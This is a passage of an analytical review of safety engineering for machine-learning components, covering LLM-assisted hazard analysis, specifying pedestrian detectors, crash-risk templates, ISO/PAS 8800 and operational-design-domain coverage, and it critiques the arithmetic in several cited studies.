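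On these numbers, the model would need to find about 84 per cent of hazards by itself for this way of working to match the unaided engineer. Siddique's paper gives this threshold as 74 per cent, which doesn't follow from its own formula.

Siddique compares four ways of working:

| Arrangement | Who does what | Predicted share found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The model drafts a list and an engineer reviews it. | 68% |
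| Tool augmentation | Engineers do the analysis, and the model handles formatting and cross-references. | 84% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges their lists. | 88% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer finishes a list and then asks the model for gaps. | 90% |

Siddique chose the values as plausible illustrations, without running an experiment, and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Some assumptions are also rather harsh. The attention factor, for example, implies that an engineer who spends 30 per cent of the time looking for new hazards finds only 30 per cent as many. In practice, engineers find the obvious hazards first, so the loss would probably be smaller.

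The comparison between the arrangements isn't quite fair either, because independent analysis uses three engineers and serial dependency uses one. The formula for serial dependency gives 73 per cent with three reviewers, and the formula for independent analysis gives 84 per cent with one engineer. The 84 per cent can't be right, because it is slightly less than the engineer finds alone, and merging in a second list doesn't remove anything from the first. The values assumed for the blind spots people and models share are inconsistent with the skill assumed for the engineer.

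The basic worry is still reasonable. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. But the experiment didn't involve hazard analysis or test whether people should write their own list first. A direct test would give some teams the machine's list before they start and others the same list after they finish, with equal hours for both. Siddique calls for controlled studies that compare these arrangements.

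Until someone tests Siddique's theory that seeing a model's list narrows engineers' thinking, it seems sensible for engineers to write their own list first. This takes some of the time that the model would have saved, but it protects against the narrowing if the theory is right. The radiotherapy study followed roughly this order, since the experts finished both of their analyses before anyone consulted a model. Fraunhofer's tool generates hazards first, and engineers then review them. Its lower completeness fits Siddique's theory, but a weak draft and a light review would have the same effect without any narrowing.

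### A tool that analyses itself

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can contribute to an accident, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues therefore applied STPA to their own STPA tool, an approach they call *meta-STPA*, in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer on call. The unsafe actions include failing to log a request to the model and emailing a report that still contains errors. Another hazard is that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the results.

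They used this to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as recording which version of the model produced each result. Another 21 rules cover what the model writes. For example, every safety requirement must be measurable and name who is responsible for it.

The tool also uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to create four empty slots for every command in the control diagram, one for each kind of unsafe command. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, overconfident claims, broken links between entries, and standards that aren't on a reference list. If errors remain, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

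Tetteh and colleagues tested the 21 written rules on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score was 1.03 without rules, 1.05 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the written rules.

These measures cover how the analysis is written and whether the table is full. They don't measure whether an entry is true or whether the analysis has left out wheelchair users. A wrong explanation of why a slot doesn't apply could also pass. In one test, a model's answers for eight slots were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". The log records what happened, but someone who only counted filled slots would think the model had considered all eight.

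The language model also drafts the control diagram. If the model leaves out a controller, such as a remote operator, the software creates no slots for that controller's commands.

The evidence that the tool can find its own governance rules is weaker than it first appears. Tetteh and colleagues counted all eight rules as recovered when two strong models analysed the tool, and three when a weaker pair did. But they counted with a program that searches the text for certain words. In a later test with the weaker pair, the analysis written without any rules scored six out of eight, while the one written with the full set scored three. A longer description of the same tool also raised the score. Tetteh and colleagues report these results and advise against treating the count as a measure of how strong the rules are.

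The choice of model also made a large difference on ordinary systems. Five models analysed automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system under the same rules. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers have independently scored these analyses, so it isn't known how many of the extra entries are real hazards rather than repeats or mistakes.

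## How is a learned component specified, and how is the specification checked?

Once a team has found the hazards, it has to turn them into requirements that engineers can build and test against. This is routine for the brakes but much harder for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down exactly what the detector should recognise.

### Why "pedestrian" has no complete written definition

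*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) treats a pedestrian detector as a function that takes an array of pixels and answers yes or no. A *complete specification* fixes the answer for every permitted input. A *partial specification* is a rule that every input and its output must satisfy, but it leaves some answers open.

Salay and Czarnecki give two examples of such rules. Under the first, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. Under the second, an object that is 8 feet (2.4 m) tall or more is not a pedestrian. The rules do not cover someone who sits in a wheelchair, has lost an arm or has their head hidden behind a sign. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the rules are very likely to hold. A shop-window mannequin meets the first rule but is not a pedestrian, and a performer on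 stilts can be a pedestrian and still be over 8 feet tall.

Even a perfect rule would be hard to apply. To check the first rule against an image, a program has to find legs, arms, a torso and a head among the pixels, and "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". This difficulty is called the *grounding problem*. Developers can partly address it by describing the body as a jointed wire frame that a program can compare with an image, but they still have to fit the frame using examples. Salay and Czarnecki cite psychological evidence that rules can capture human categories only partially, and that examples are also needed.

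The lack of a specification undermines much of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults and breakdowns. Its part on software lists 83 methods. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the verification and testing methods would remain usable in two situations, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones:

| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
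|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A typical neural network has neither a complete specification nor an inner structure that people can interpret, so the usable share is at most 26 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing.

An earlier study, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), found that about 40 per cent of the techniques for individual software units don't apply to learned components at all. Some of these losses matter little, such as the ban on using the same variable name for several things, which has no counterpart in a trained network. Losing the ability to derive tests from a full set of requirements is much more serious.

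### Can the training data be the specification?

According to the National Academies, training examples take the place of a written specification. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, similarly write that data specify the behaviour of learned components. This fairly describes how developers convey what they want. But a specification should also be a basis for deciding whether the finished component is acceptable, and training data serve this purpose badly.

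Suppose the team trains two detectors on the same 100,000 labelled images, none of which shows a wheelchair. Both detectors reproduce every label, but on the street only one recognises wheelchair users. The training data give no grounds for rejecting the other. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a training set covers only the cases in it, whereas a written rule can cover infinitely many.

They add that training doesn't count as verification, because it fits the model to the examples by construction. Rueß and Burton point out that even this fit can be imperfect, because training is a heuristic search and may produce a network that gets some of its own training examples wrong.

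The labels can also be wrong or inconsistent. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical study that used labels from three retinal specialists. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote. If the data were the specification, this change in labelling would have changed the specification, even though the images stayed the same.

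Carmakers have a similar problem when the people who label images have no written rule to follow and each has to make one up. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) cites a participant who described labellers' confusion about which lane a vehicle is in while it changes lanes.

Training data are therefore better treated as one part of the specification, with written requirements of their own.

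### What partial specifications can do

Salay and Czarnecki propose that a learned component should have two kinds of requirement: the strongest partial specification the team can write, and requirements on the data. The partial specification can include *invariants*, which are changes to the input that must not change the answer. If F is the detector and g is the change, then for every image I:

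F(g(I)) = F(I)

A specification can say, for example, that a network's answer should stay the same if the contents of the image move one pixel to the right, or if it starts to snow. Developers can use such rules to create more training images, penalise violations during training, check the trained network, and monitor it on the road.

Invariants are easy to get wrong. Suppose shifting the image by one pixel must never change the detector's answer. Applied 1,920 times to an image 1,920 pixels wide, this rule would require the detector to report a person who is no longer in the picture. The team has to limit the rule to shifts that keep the person in view, and likewise limit any rule about added snow to amounts that don't hide them.

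A detector that always outputs "no" satisfies every invariant and the 8-foot rule. The rule about arms and legs would exclude it, but that is the rule with the grounding problem. Invariants therefore do little to prevent missed pedestrians unless the team combines them with labelled images. If the detector must output "yes" for a particular image, the snow invariant means it must also output "yes" for snowy versions of that image.

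Sometimes the team can avoid the problem by setting a broader requirement. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". They argue that engineers can specify the second precisely and program it using radar or laser sensors, and should do so wherever the resulting behaviour is acceptable. The broader requirement would protect wheelchair users even if nobody on the team had thought of them. But the car might brake hard for an empty cardboard box when a lorry is following closely.

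### The semantic gap

Rueß and Burton use *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They attribute it to the system's unpredictable surroundings, its complexity, and the practice of giving it decisions that people make by intuition or ethical judgement. A driving instructor can tell a learner to watch out for pedestrians, and the learner will know that this includes a toddler crawling after a ball or a man lying in the road. Engineers can't rely on a detector to cover such cases if the specification leaves them out.

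Some of these gaps are insufficiencies of specification, such as the missing requirement for jaywalkers in Uber's test car.

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on automated driving at five companies. Participants could often work out roughly how accurate perception had to be for a given function, but found it harder to derive requirements on data and labels from that. One participant didn't believe that written requirements could capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle, and expected to start with a rough set and learn the rest from road tests.

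Starting this way is practical, and tests reveal conditions that nobody wrote down. But engineers may revise a requirement to match what the car already does, and then they can no longer use it to show that the car's behavior is wrong.

### From a hazard to a bounding box

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a process for deriving requirements on a learned component and building a safety case for it. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the first two, the team works out what the component must contribute to meeting the whole system's safety requirements, and translates this into terms that developers can measure.

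In one example, a car's detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 m away. The detector outputs *bounding boxes*, rectangles drawn around objects in the image, so the team has to express "correct position" in terms of boxes. The team therefore requires that no box be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For a pedestrian 180 pixels tall and 60 wide, the box can be up to 198 pixels tall and 66 wide.

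This requirement is easy to test, but it covers only boxes that are too large. Suppose the car estimates distance from the height of the box. For a person 20 m away, a box that is 10 per cent too tall gives a distance of about 18 m, so the car brakes slightly early, while one that is 10 per cent too short gives about 22 m, so the car brakes late. The second error is more dangerous, but the requirement permits it. A detector that draws no boxes would also satisfy the requirement.

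The guidance also requires the detector to place features within 5 pixels of their true position, identify the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and work in all expected lighting, regardless of the person's pose. The accuracy figure needs a definition. If accuracy means the share of frames classified correctly, and only 5 per cent of frames contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and meets the accuracy requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on a single measure. Separate limits on missed people and false alarms would be safer.

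AMLAS doesn't check whether the original safety requirements were complete. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes their completeness an explicit assumption of the safety case. If the braking team has forgotten to forbid hard braking in an empty lane, the team can follow all six stages carefully and still have no requirement against it.

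### How far ahead must the detector see?

The required detection distance depends on the car and the road as well as on the detector. For a speed v, a delay t before braking and a constant deceleration a, the earlier stopping calculation becomes:

d = vt + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, instead of the earlier 0.3. The team therefore requires the detector to recognise people at 19 m, and the detector passes every test of this requirement.

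On a wet road the car can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs about 31 m to stop. The detector still recognises the person at 19 m, as specified, and the car hits them at about 35 km/h. As in the first wet-road example, the error is in D, the assumptions about the road, so more training images wouldn't help.

The team has at least three ways to correct it:

- **Require detection at 31 m.** This is harder for the detector, because a person at that distance looks about 40 per cent smaller than at 19 m.
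- **Limit the speed to 37 km/h on wet roads.** At that speed, the car can stop within 19 m even at 4 m/s². But it now needs a reliable way to recognise a wet road.
- **Exclude wet roads from the operational design domain.** The car then has to recognise when it has left that domain, which several of the engineers in the interview study named as a difficulty.

The second and third remedies leave the detector's requirement unchanged, but someone has to write and check a new requirement for another part of the car.

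### What the controller needs from perception

Rueß and Burton describe a more general way to derive a detector's requirement, by working backwards from the controller that uses its output. Let S be the set of safe states, which here are those in which the car can still stop before it reaches the person. (This S is not the specification S used earlier.) The *weakest precondition*, wp(controller)(S), is the set of all inputs to the controller that lead it to keep the car in a safe state. The requirement on perception is then:

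for every x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

Whenever the car is in a safe state, perception's output must let the controller keep it safe. This requirement is weaker than requiring perception to be right every time, so it shows which errors the car can tolerate.

On a dry road, the car needs 19 m to stop. If the detector produces ten outputs a second, the car travels 1.4 m between outputs. If the detector misses a person 25 m away, the car is 23.6 m from them at the next output and can still stop. If it misses them at 20 m, only 18.6 m remain, which is too little. The detector may therefore miss the person in a single frame at 25 m, but must not do so when they are closer than 20.4 m.

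The compact formula does not show that the set of acceptable outputs must depend on the real state of the road. Otherwise, a false report of an empty lane would pass, because not braking is safe when the lane really is empty.

The method can also show when the team may change the controller without re-examining the detector. The new controller must tolerate every detector output that the old one tolerated. Suppose the team reduces the braking from 8 m/s² to 4 m/s² for comfort. The car then needs 31 m to stop even on a dry road, and a detector that was good enough before no longer is. Rueß and Burton print this condition backwards, which would allow a new controller that tolerates less than the old one.

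The paper presents the method as an initial idea that still needs testing on real systems. Calculating a weakest precondition for a real car would require a manageable mathematical model of the car, its controller and the street.

### From missed frames to crashes

Every detector misses some people in some frames, so a team also needs to know how many misses are acceptable. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template called ISCaP for connecting a detector's measured error rate to the risk of a crash.

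ISCaP uses *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. The crash probability for a pattern is the product of three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in that situation, and how often the two together end in a crash. The team sets an upper limit for each number and adds up the results for all patterns.

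Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, in which an automated car approaches a stopped car and its laser-based detector misses it:

1. The automated car travels at up to 40 km/h, and the detector produces ten outputs a second. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds makes a collision unavoidable. That is five frames.
2. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 14 missed frames.
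3. In recorded street scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of crowded ones. With a margin for sampling error, the limits are 6.7 and 11 per cent.
4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent of each other, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 in crowded ones.
5. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, this gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

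The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 in 10 million per frame. Each frame lasts only a tenth of a second, and the study assumes one such approach every 500 m, so the limit would allow a crash every 5,000 km.

The true rate could be much lower, because Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and count every sequence of 14 misses as a crash. The figure is useful for finding where more evidence would help, though it can't show that the car is safe. Nearly 90 per cent of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 test frames. If they had tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones (1,479) and found the same miss rate, the limit would have fallen almost ninefold.

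The assumption that misses are independent is more worrying. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 has an unusual shape that the detector misses in every frame. This would raise the overall miss rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, which a tester could easily overlook, but at least 1 approach in 1,000 would be dangerous, ten times the calculated limit. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that unusual cars need a different formula. The same problem arises if a pedestrian detector consistently misses wheelchair users.

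ISCaP includes a separate term for unidentified patterns, and its value has to come from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. One suggestion is to use an American list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6 per cent. This generously assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

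ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so following it doesn't make up for an incomplete list of hazards.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, summarises what the developers of the AI component must do:

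- They write a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements, and justify why meeting these would be enough.
- They trace each requirement to its source. This can be a safety requirement on the component, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a known cause of wrong outputs such as a triggering condition.
- They analyse the safety of the component's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its internal parts.
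- They report any requirement that the component doesn't fully meet, or meets only for some inputs, to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system.

The duty to report is especially useful for learned components, which rarely meet a requirement in all conditions. If the braking team reports that its detector is unreliable when the sun is low, the vehicle's engineers can add radar or reduce the speed.

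Hawkins illustrates the process with a detector for stop signs. It starts with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable. The team then considers how many signs the car will meet, how many frames its decision software needs, and how quickly the car can stop in adverse road conditions. This leads to three safety requirements: the detector must recognise stop signs in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 m, must rarely report signs that don't exist, and must place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. The guide doesn't include the calculation behind these numbers.

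The next step combines all three into one requirement, a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors reflects missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. But a detector can meet it without meeting the original requirements. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of the signs, locates the others perfectly and never raises a false alarm. Its score, on the usual calculation, is 0.90, so it passes, even though it recognises signs in only 90 per cent of frames and the safety requirement was 95 per cent.

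Hawkins states that the team must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but the suggested check on position would not do this. The team needs to know that any box that breaks the 1.2 m limit also fails the score. The check would show only the converse, that any box that fails the score also breaks the limit.

### Four ways to check a specification

Hawkins and colleagues describe expert review as one of the two most common methods for validating requirements on learned components. Reviewers can notice unclear wording. For example, Hawkins and colleagues require that, where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which someone could read as allowing it to report nonexistent signs in 98 per cent of frames. Paterson and colleagues' version is clearer, with a limit of 1 per cent. A reviewer might also calculate that, at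 ten frames a second, even 1 per cent means a false sign every ten seconds on average, so the car must not brake in response to a single frame.

Reviewers who know about wet roads can also question the 19 m figure in the braking car's specification. But they can't tell from a document how a network will behave, and they may overlook the same things the team did.

**Tracing** means linking every hazard to the requirements that control it, and every requirement back to its source. It reveals hazards that have no requirement and requirements that serve no purpose, but not hazards missing from the list. A link also doesn't prove that meeting one requirement guarantees meeting the other. For example, the stop-sign score traces to the 95 per cent requirement, but a detector can achieve that score and still fail the requirement.

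Simulation with deliberate errors is a better test of whether requirements are strong enough, and the team can run it before training anything. The team replaces the detector with a program that makes the worst errors the requirements allow. For the braking car, this program would report each person at exactly 19 m. If the simulated car hits someone, the requirement is too weak, however good the real detector turns out to be.

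Salay and colleagues suggest two further uses for known error patterns. Engineers can insert a pattern into many simulated drives and count the crashes to see how dangerous it is. They can also simulate the driving situation many times and check whether every crash contains a known pattern, because a crash without one reveals a gap in the analysis.

The results depend on what the simulation includes. If every simulated road is dry, the 19 m requirement passes. They also depend on the timing of the errors. A program that misses the stopped car in a random 5 per cent of frames will almost never miss it 14 times in one approach, but a real detector that can't recognise a particular car may miss it every time.

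**Formal proof** is possible when the team can state a property mathematically. A common example is *local robustness*, which means that changing a given image by less than a certain amount never alters the answer. In the stop-sign example, the team uses the tool DeepCert to find out how much haze the detector can tolerate. For each image in a test set, DeepCert can prove that no amount of haze up to a stated limit will cause a misclassification, whereas ordinary testing can only sample some of those amounts.

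The proof applies only to the images in the set, and the mathematical haze may not look like real fog. Paterson and colleagues add that such methods can't yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial products. Local robustness also doesn't mean the original answer was right. If a detector misses a wheelchair user on a clear day, a proof of local robustness means it will also miss the same person in light haze.

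## How is coverage of operating conditions and data checked?

Simulations, road tests and training images are useful only for the conditions they include, so the team has to compare those conditions with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. This comparison can show only completeness relative to the team's description of the ODD, so its value depends on how good that description is.

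### Writing the ODD as parameters and ranges

A program can check coverage only if the ODD is a list of parameters, each with a range of permitted values. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort such parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, operational parameters describe what the system is doing, and system health parameters describe which faults or wear it must tolerate. For the braking car, the list could begin like this:

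| Parameter | Group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Environmental | 10 to 100,000 lux |
| Rain | Environmental | 0 to 8 mm an hour |
| Speed of the car | Operational | 0 to 50 km/h |
| Dirt on the lens | System health | 0 to 5 per cent of its area |

Ranges alone aren't enough, because some combinations of permitted values can't occur. If the team adds road surface to the list, for example, the ranges would allow heavy rain on a dry road. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ODD's *taxonomy* (its parameters and their ranges) from its *ontology* (the relations between the parameters). They find that experts can often state the ranges easily, but some relations are almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather. As a result, ODD descriptions are often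 incomplete.

Their remedy is to calculate the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. If a new condition gets scores a₁, a₂ and so on from the recorded ones, its total score is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

and it belongs to the ODD if the total reaches a set threshold. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.7. This captures relations that nobody wrote down, but it can't add a parameter that nobody recorded. It would also be circular to use the same recordings as evidence that the data cover the ODD, because the calculation drew the ODD around them.

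### Six kinds of data

Kaakai and colleagues also sort the data that a component can meet in operation. In their example, a learned model helps an aircraft take off. The component that contains the model has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too few recordings from below sea level to train the model there, so the model's own ODD starts at 0 feet. Relative to the model's ODD, the six categories are:

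| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has moved inside the ODD | The same outlier, with its altitude scaled to 2,000 feet by mistake |
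| Novelty | Data that look nominal only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than the model was trained for |

The printed definition of a corner case requires only one parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case, but the examples have two at their limits. Some corner cases are infeasible. For example, no aircraft takes off at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.

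Whether a condition is nominal, an edge case or an outlier depends on whether the team is using the operational design domain (ODD) of the model or that of the surrounding component. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component. A take-off from below sea level is an outlier for the model, but the component still has to handle it, so other software must keep that input away from the model.

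An outlier can also be a sign that the operational design domain (ODD) is wrong. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or a requirement is missing and the ODD's upper speed limit should be higher.

Novelties are the hardest to handle. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect them during operation, because developers who knew which feature to monitor would have made it a parameter. Suppose the braking car's detector was trained only on images of people on foot. An image of a wheelchair user at noon, in dry weather and at 30 km/h, would then be well within every range in the team's list, so nothing would mark it as unusual.

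### Counting combinations

A detector can work in daytime rain and on dry nights but fail in rain at night, so the team also has to test combinations of conditions. If it lists eight conditions and divides each into five values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 full combinations, far too many to run on a test track.

The usual compromise is to cover every combination of a few conditions at a time. With n conditions of v values each, the number of combinations of t conditions is

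C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions out of n. The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test. For eight conditions with five values, the numbers are:

| Conditions at a time | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 × 25 | 700 |
| 3 | 56 × 125 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 70 × 625 | 43,750 |
| 8 | 1 × 390,625 | 390,625 |

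Each test covers 28 pairs of values because it sets all eight conditions. The team needs at least 25 tests to cover all 700 pairs, since any two conditions have 25 pairs of values and each test covers only one of them. 49 well-chosen tests are enough. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) mentions a similar measure, projection coverage, as a way to avoid a combinatorial explosion when testing learned components.

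But 49 tests contain at most 49 × 56 = 2,744 of the 7,000 triples, so more than 60 per cent of the triples remain untested. A smaller example shows why this matters. Take three conditions that are either present or absent:

| Test | Low sun | Wet road | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of answers, so pair coverage is 100 per cent. The detector still passes all four tests if it misses people only when the sun is low, the road reflects the sunlight and the person wears dark clothes.

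Coverage is also measured only against the conditions on the list. Suppose the team's tests cover all 700 pairs, but everyone in them is walking. A reviewer then adds a ninth condition for how the person is moving: walking, running, using a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle or riding a scooter. There are now 36 × 25 = 900 pairs. The tests cover the original 700 and the 40 new pairs that involve walking, so coverage falls from 100 to 82 per cent, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

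### A method for complete coverage

Some researchers want to cover every relevant combination, not just the pairs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try to make this feasible by first shrinking the number of combinations. Their method has five steps:

1. **Group related parameters.** For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, provided that this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety.
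2. **Find the dependencies.** Some follow from physics, and the team can write them as exact formulas. It has to estimate others statistically from data.
3. **Remove combinations** that are impossible or not critical to safety. A team may also remove very unlikely ones, but only if the certification authority accepts this.
4. **Divide each range into bins**, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
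5. **Compare the bins with the tests.** A combination counts as covered if at least one data point falls into it. The team turns the missing combinations into new tests and repeats the comparison until coverage reaches 100 per cent.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder, by climbing or descending. They described each encounter with five parameters:

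| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. With a single bin for the intruder's vertical speed and another for the previous advice, 192,000 remain.

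They then removed two groups of encounters. The first consists of those in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come dangerously close in the time left. With t seconds to go, they kept altitude differences of up to

100 + 53.3 × t feet

subject to the overall limit of 1,500 feet. The 100 feet is the vertical distance that counts as a near collision, and 53.3 feet per second is the fastest rate at which one aircraft can close the gap. With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. After about 26 seconds it reaches 1,500 feet, and the formula excludes nothing.

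The second group contains encounters where the pilot's own aircraft is moving away from the intruder's altitude. Removing both groups cut the number of combinations by about 60 per cent, from 192,000 to 76,416.

Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 per cent. Before the two removals, the same data covered 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.4 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the combinations it covered were among those removed as irrelevant. Nobody had designed the original simulations for coverage, so the low figure isn't a criticism of them, but it shows that a dataset can have many rows and still cover few combinations. Engineers can use the list of missing combinations to choose specific encounters to simulate next.

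### What the reduction assumes

Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is true only under strong assumptions, most importantly that the intruder flies level.

Suppose the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart with 10 seconds left. The formula excludes this encounter because one aircraft alone can't close the gap in time. But if both move towards each other at full speed, they are within 100 feet after about 8.4 seconds. Stefani and colleagues explain that the limit should use the sum of both speeds when the intruder can also climb or descend. A team that reused the published limit for ordinary traffic without this change would exclude real conflicts.

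The rule for aircraft that are moving apart has the same problem. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per minute seems to be moving away from an intruder above it. But if the intruder is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, the gap closes by 1,500 feet every minute.

Even with an intruder in level flight, it seems risky to test without encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, because the system's advice can bring them back together. If the pilot is descending safely below the intruder and the system wrongly advises a climb, the advice creates the danger. A test set without such encounters can't reveal this mistake.

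Most of the reduction, however, comes from the two parameters that Stefani and colleagues cut to one bin each. This removed 99.7 per cent of the combinations, so each remaining combination stands for 9 × 32 = 288 original ones, and a single data point marks them all as covered. They justify dropping the previous advice by saying that it serves to keep the advice from oscillating and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But the previous advice is still an input to the system, so a correct answer when there was no earlier advice doesn't show that the answer is also correct just after the system has told the pilot to climb.

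They also used equal bins throughout, although the method calls for narrower ones where a parameter is more critical. They acknowledge that early advice is far more useful than advice given a fraction of a second before a collision, which would justify narrower bins for some times than for others. Equal bins kept the demonstration simple, but they left the choice of bin widths, the step that depends most on judgement, untested.

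The braking team also couldn't yet use the method for pure categories such as walking, running and using a wheelchair, because it needs parameters that are continuous or at least have a natural order. Stefani and colleagues also note that two similar conditions in the ODD can look very different to a network, so a team can cover the ODD evenly without covering what the network has learned. A data point in a bin shows only that someone tested there, not that the system gave the right answer or would do so everywhere in the bin.

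### Complete data and representative data

A data set is *complete* if every relevant condition is present, and *representative* if the conditions appear in realistic proportions. Kuwajima and colleagues propose writing the proportions into the requirements. In their example, 40 per cent of the test data show fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights, and each condition has its own limits on errors. They criticise the common practice of collecting one pool of data and splitting it into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but it is unknown how closely either matches real road conditions.

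The two goals conflict when a condition is rare. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and the team can include 10,000 test images with one person in each. A representative set would contain about 10 wheelchair users. A detector that misses a fifth of wheelchair users would still have an 11 per cent chance of recognising all 10.

The team could instead include 1,000 wheelchair users, which would give a much better estimate for this group but spoil the overall figure. If the detector misses 1 per cent of people on foot and half of all wheelchair users, its miss rate is 5.9 per cent on the enriched set, but only about 1.05 per cent on the street. The team can correct for this by weighting each group by its real share:

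0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 1.05%

To calculate the correct average miss rate, the team has to know how common each group really is, which changes over time and from city to city. Even the correct average hides how often the system misses wheelchair users, so the team needs separate limits for the groups that matter, whichever data set it uses.

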